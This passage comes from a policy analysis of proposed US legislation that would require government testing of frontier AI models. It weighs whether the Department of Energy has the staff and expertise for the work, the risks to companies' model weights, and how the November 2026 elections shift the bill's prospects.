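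That makes money and staff the more serious problem. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), and NNSA has already struggled to build systems for rapid testing. A legal duty to test could take effect well before more people are trained in both weapons and AI, which takes years. In the meantime, weapons designers who test models have less time for their other work.

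The number of models is at least manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five leading developers and suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The Federation answers the objection about cost by noting that the centres it proposes already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Department of Defense. That argument works for testing models' hacking abilities, but not for testing nuclear risks, where the shortage is of people who know how weapons work.

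A legal duty to test could also reduce the voluntary help that testers now get. A developer can comply by delivering a model's parameters without explaining which tools and prompts make it perform best. Its engineers may write less down if they expect the government to use their notes against the company. Chemical Facility Security News argues that the fines would make the Hawley–Blumenthal programme regulation in practice from the start, whatever the senators call it.

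Representative Sam Liccardo of California, however, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party audits. Companies that accept an audit may still resist giving DOE their trained parameters, which are among their most valuable property. DOE would have to protect several companies' models at once, and a single break-in could expose them all. The senators could reduce that risk by having DOE test on the developer's computers whenever the test questions aren't secret.

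The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* objects that a government with broad power to shut down models could use it against companies it dislikes, and cites the White House's use of its existing evaluation framework as a warning. It recommends a clear threshold for action and a hearing before a judge. The Institute for Law & AI, by contrast, sees the government's improvised response to a frontier model as a reason to legislate. It argues that officials relied on powers Congress had never designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The two positions are compatible if Congress writes narrow powers and lets companies challenge them in court. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill creates no special appeal for developers.

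DOE's limited expertise is the strongest objection to putting a general programme there. Its laboratories know about nuclear weapons, power grids and some areas of biology, but the senators also want DOE to assess threats to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market, where the laboratories have no special expertise. The bill allows for independent outside assessments where feasible, and the Secretary could recommend moving the work to a new agency. It would be simpler to limit DOE to the fields it knows, as Maloy and Jacobs propose.

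### What the November elections changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their supporters have to introduce them again.

Obernolte still hoped to pass his package before then. He said on 22 November that "we actually could get this done this year", according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). But Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without him. One dispute is over state laws, which the original bill would override in some areas. Trahan's new version would let states keep stronger rules. It would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little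 human involvement. These requirements are directly relevant to harm during development.

Hawley and Blumenthal had asked for a vote on their bill in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation with regulation and that Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Johnson will lose the speakership in January, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

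The Democrats will also need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted and every Democrat agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican votes. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that lawmakers will ask CAISI about its evaluations, staffing and independence.

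A legal duty to test now looks more likely than it did before the elections, but DOE may not get the work. Senator Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is pending. According to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, her own plan includes enforceable standards from NIST and independent audits before release. Senator Mark Warner, another senior Democrat, also wants NIST to lead testing. If Congress follows either senator, the national laboratories will remain specialists who join when another agency invites them, unless Congress also passes something like the ATOMIC Act. In November, Maloy and Jacobs released an outline for broader AI safety legislation with Representative Don Beyer.
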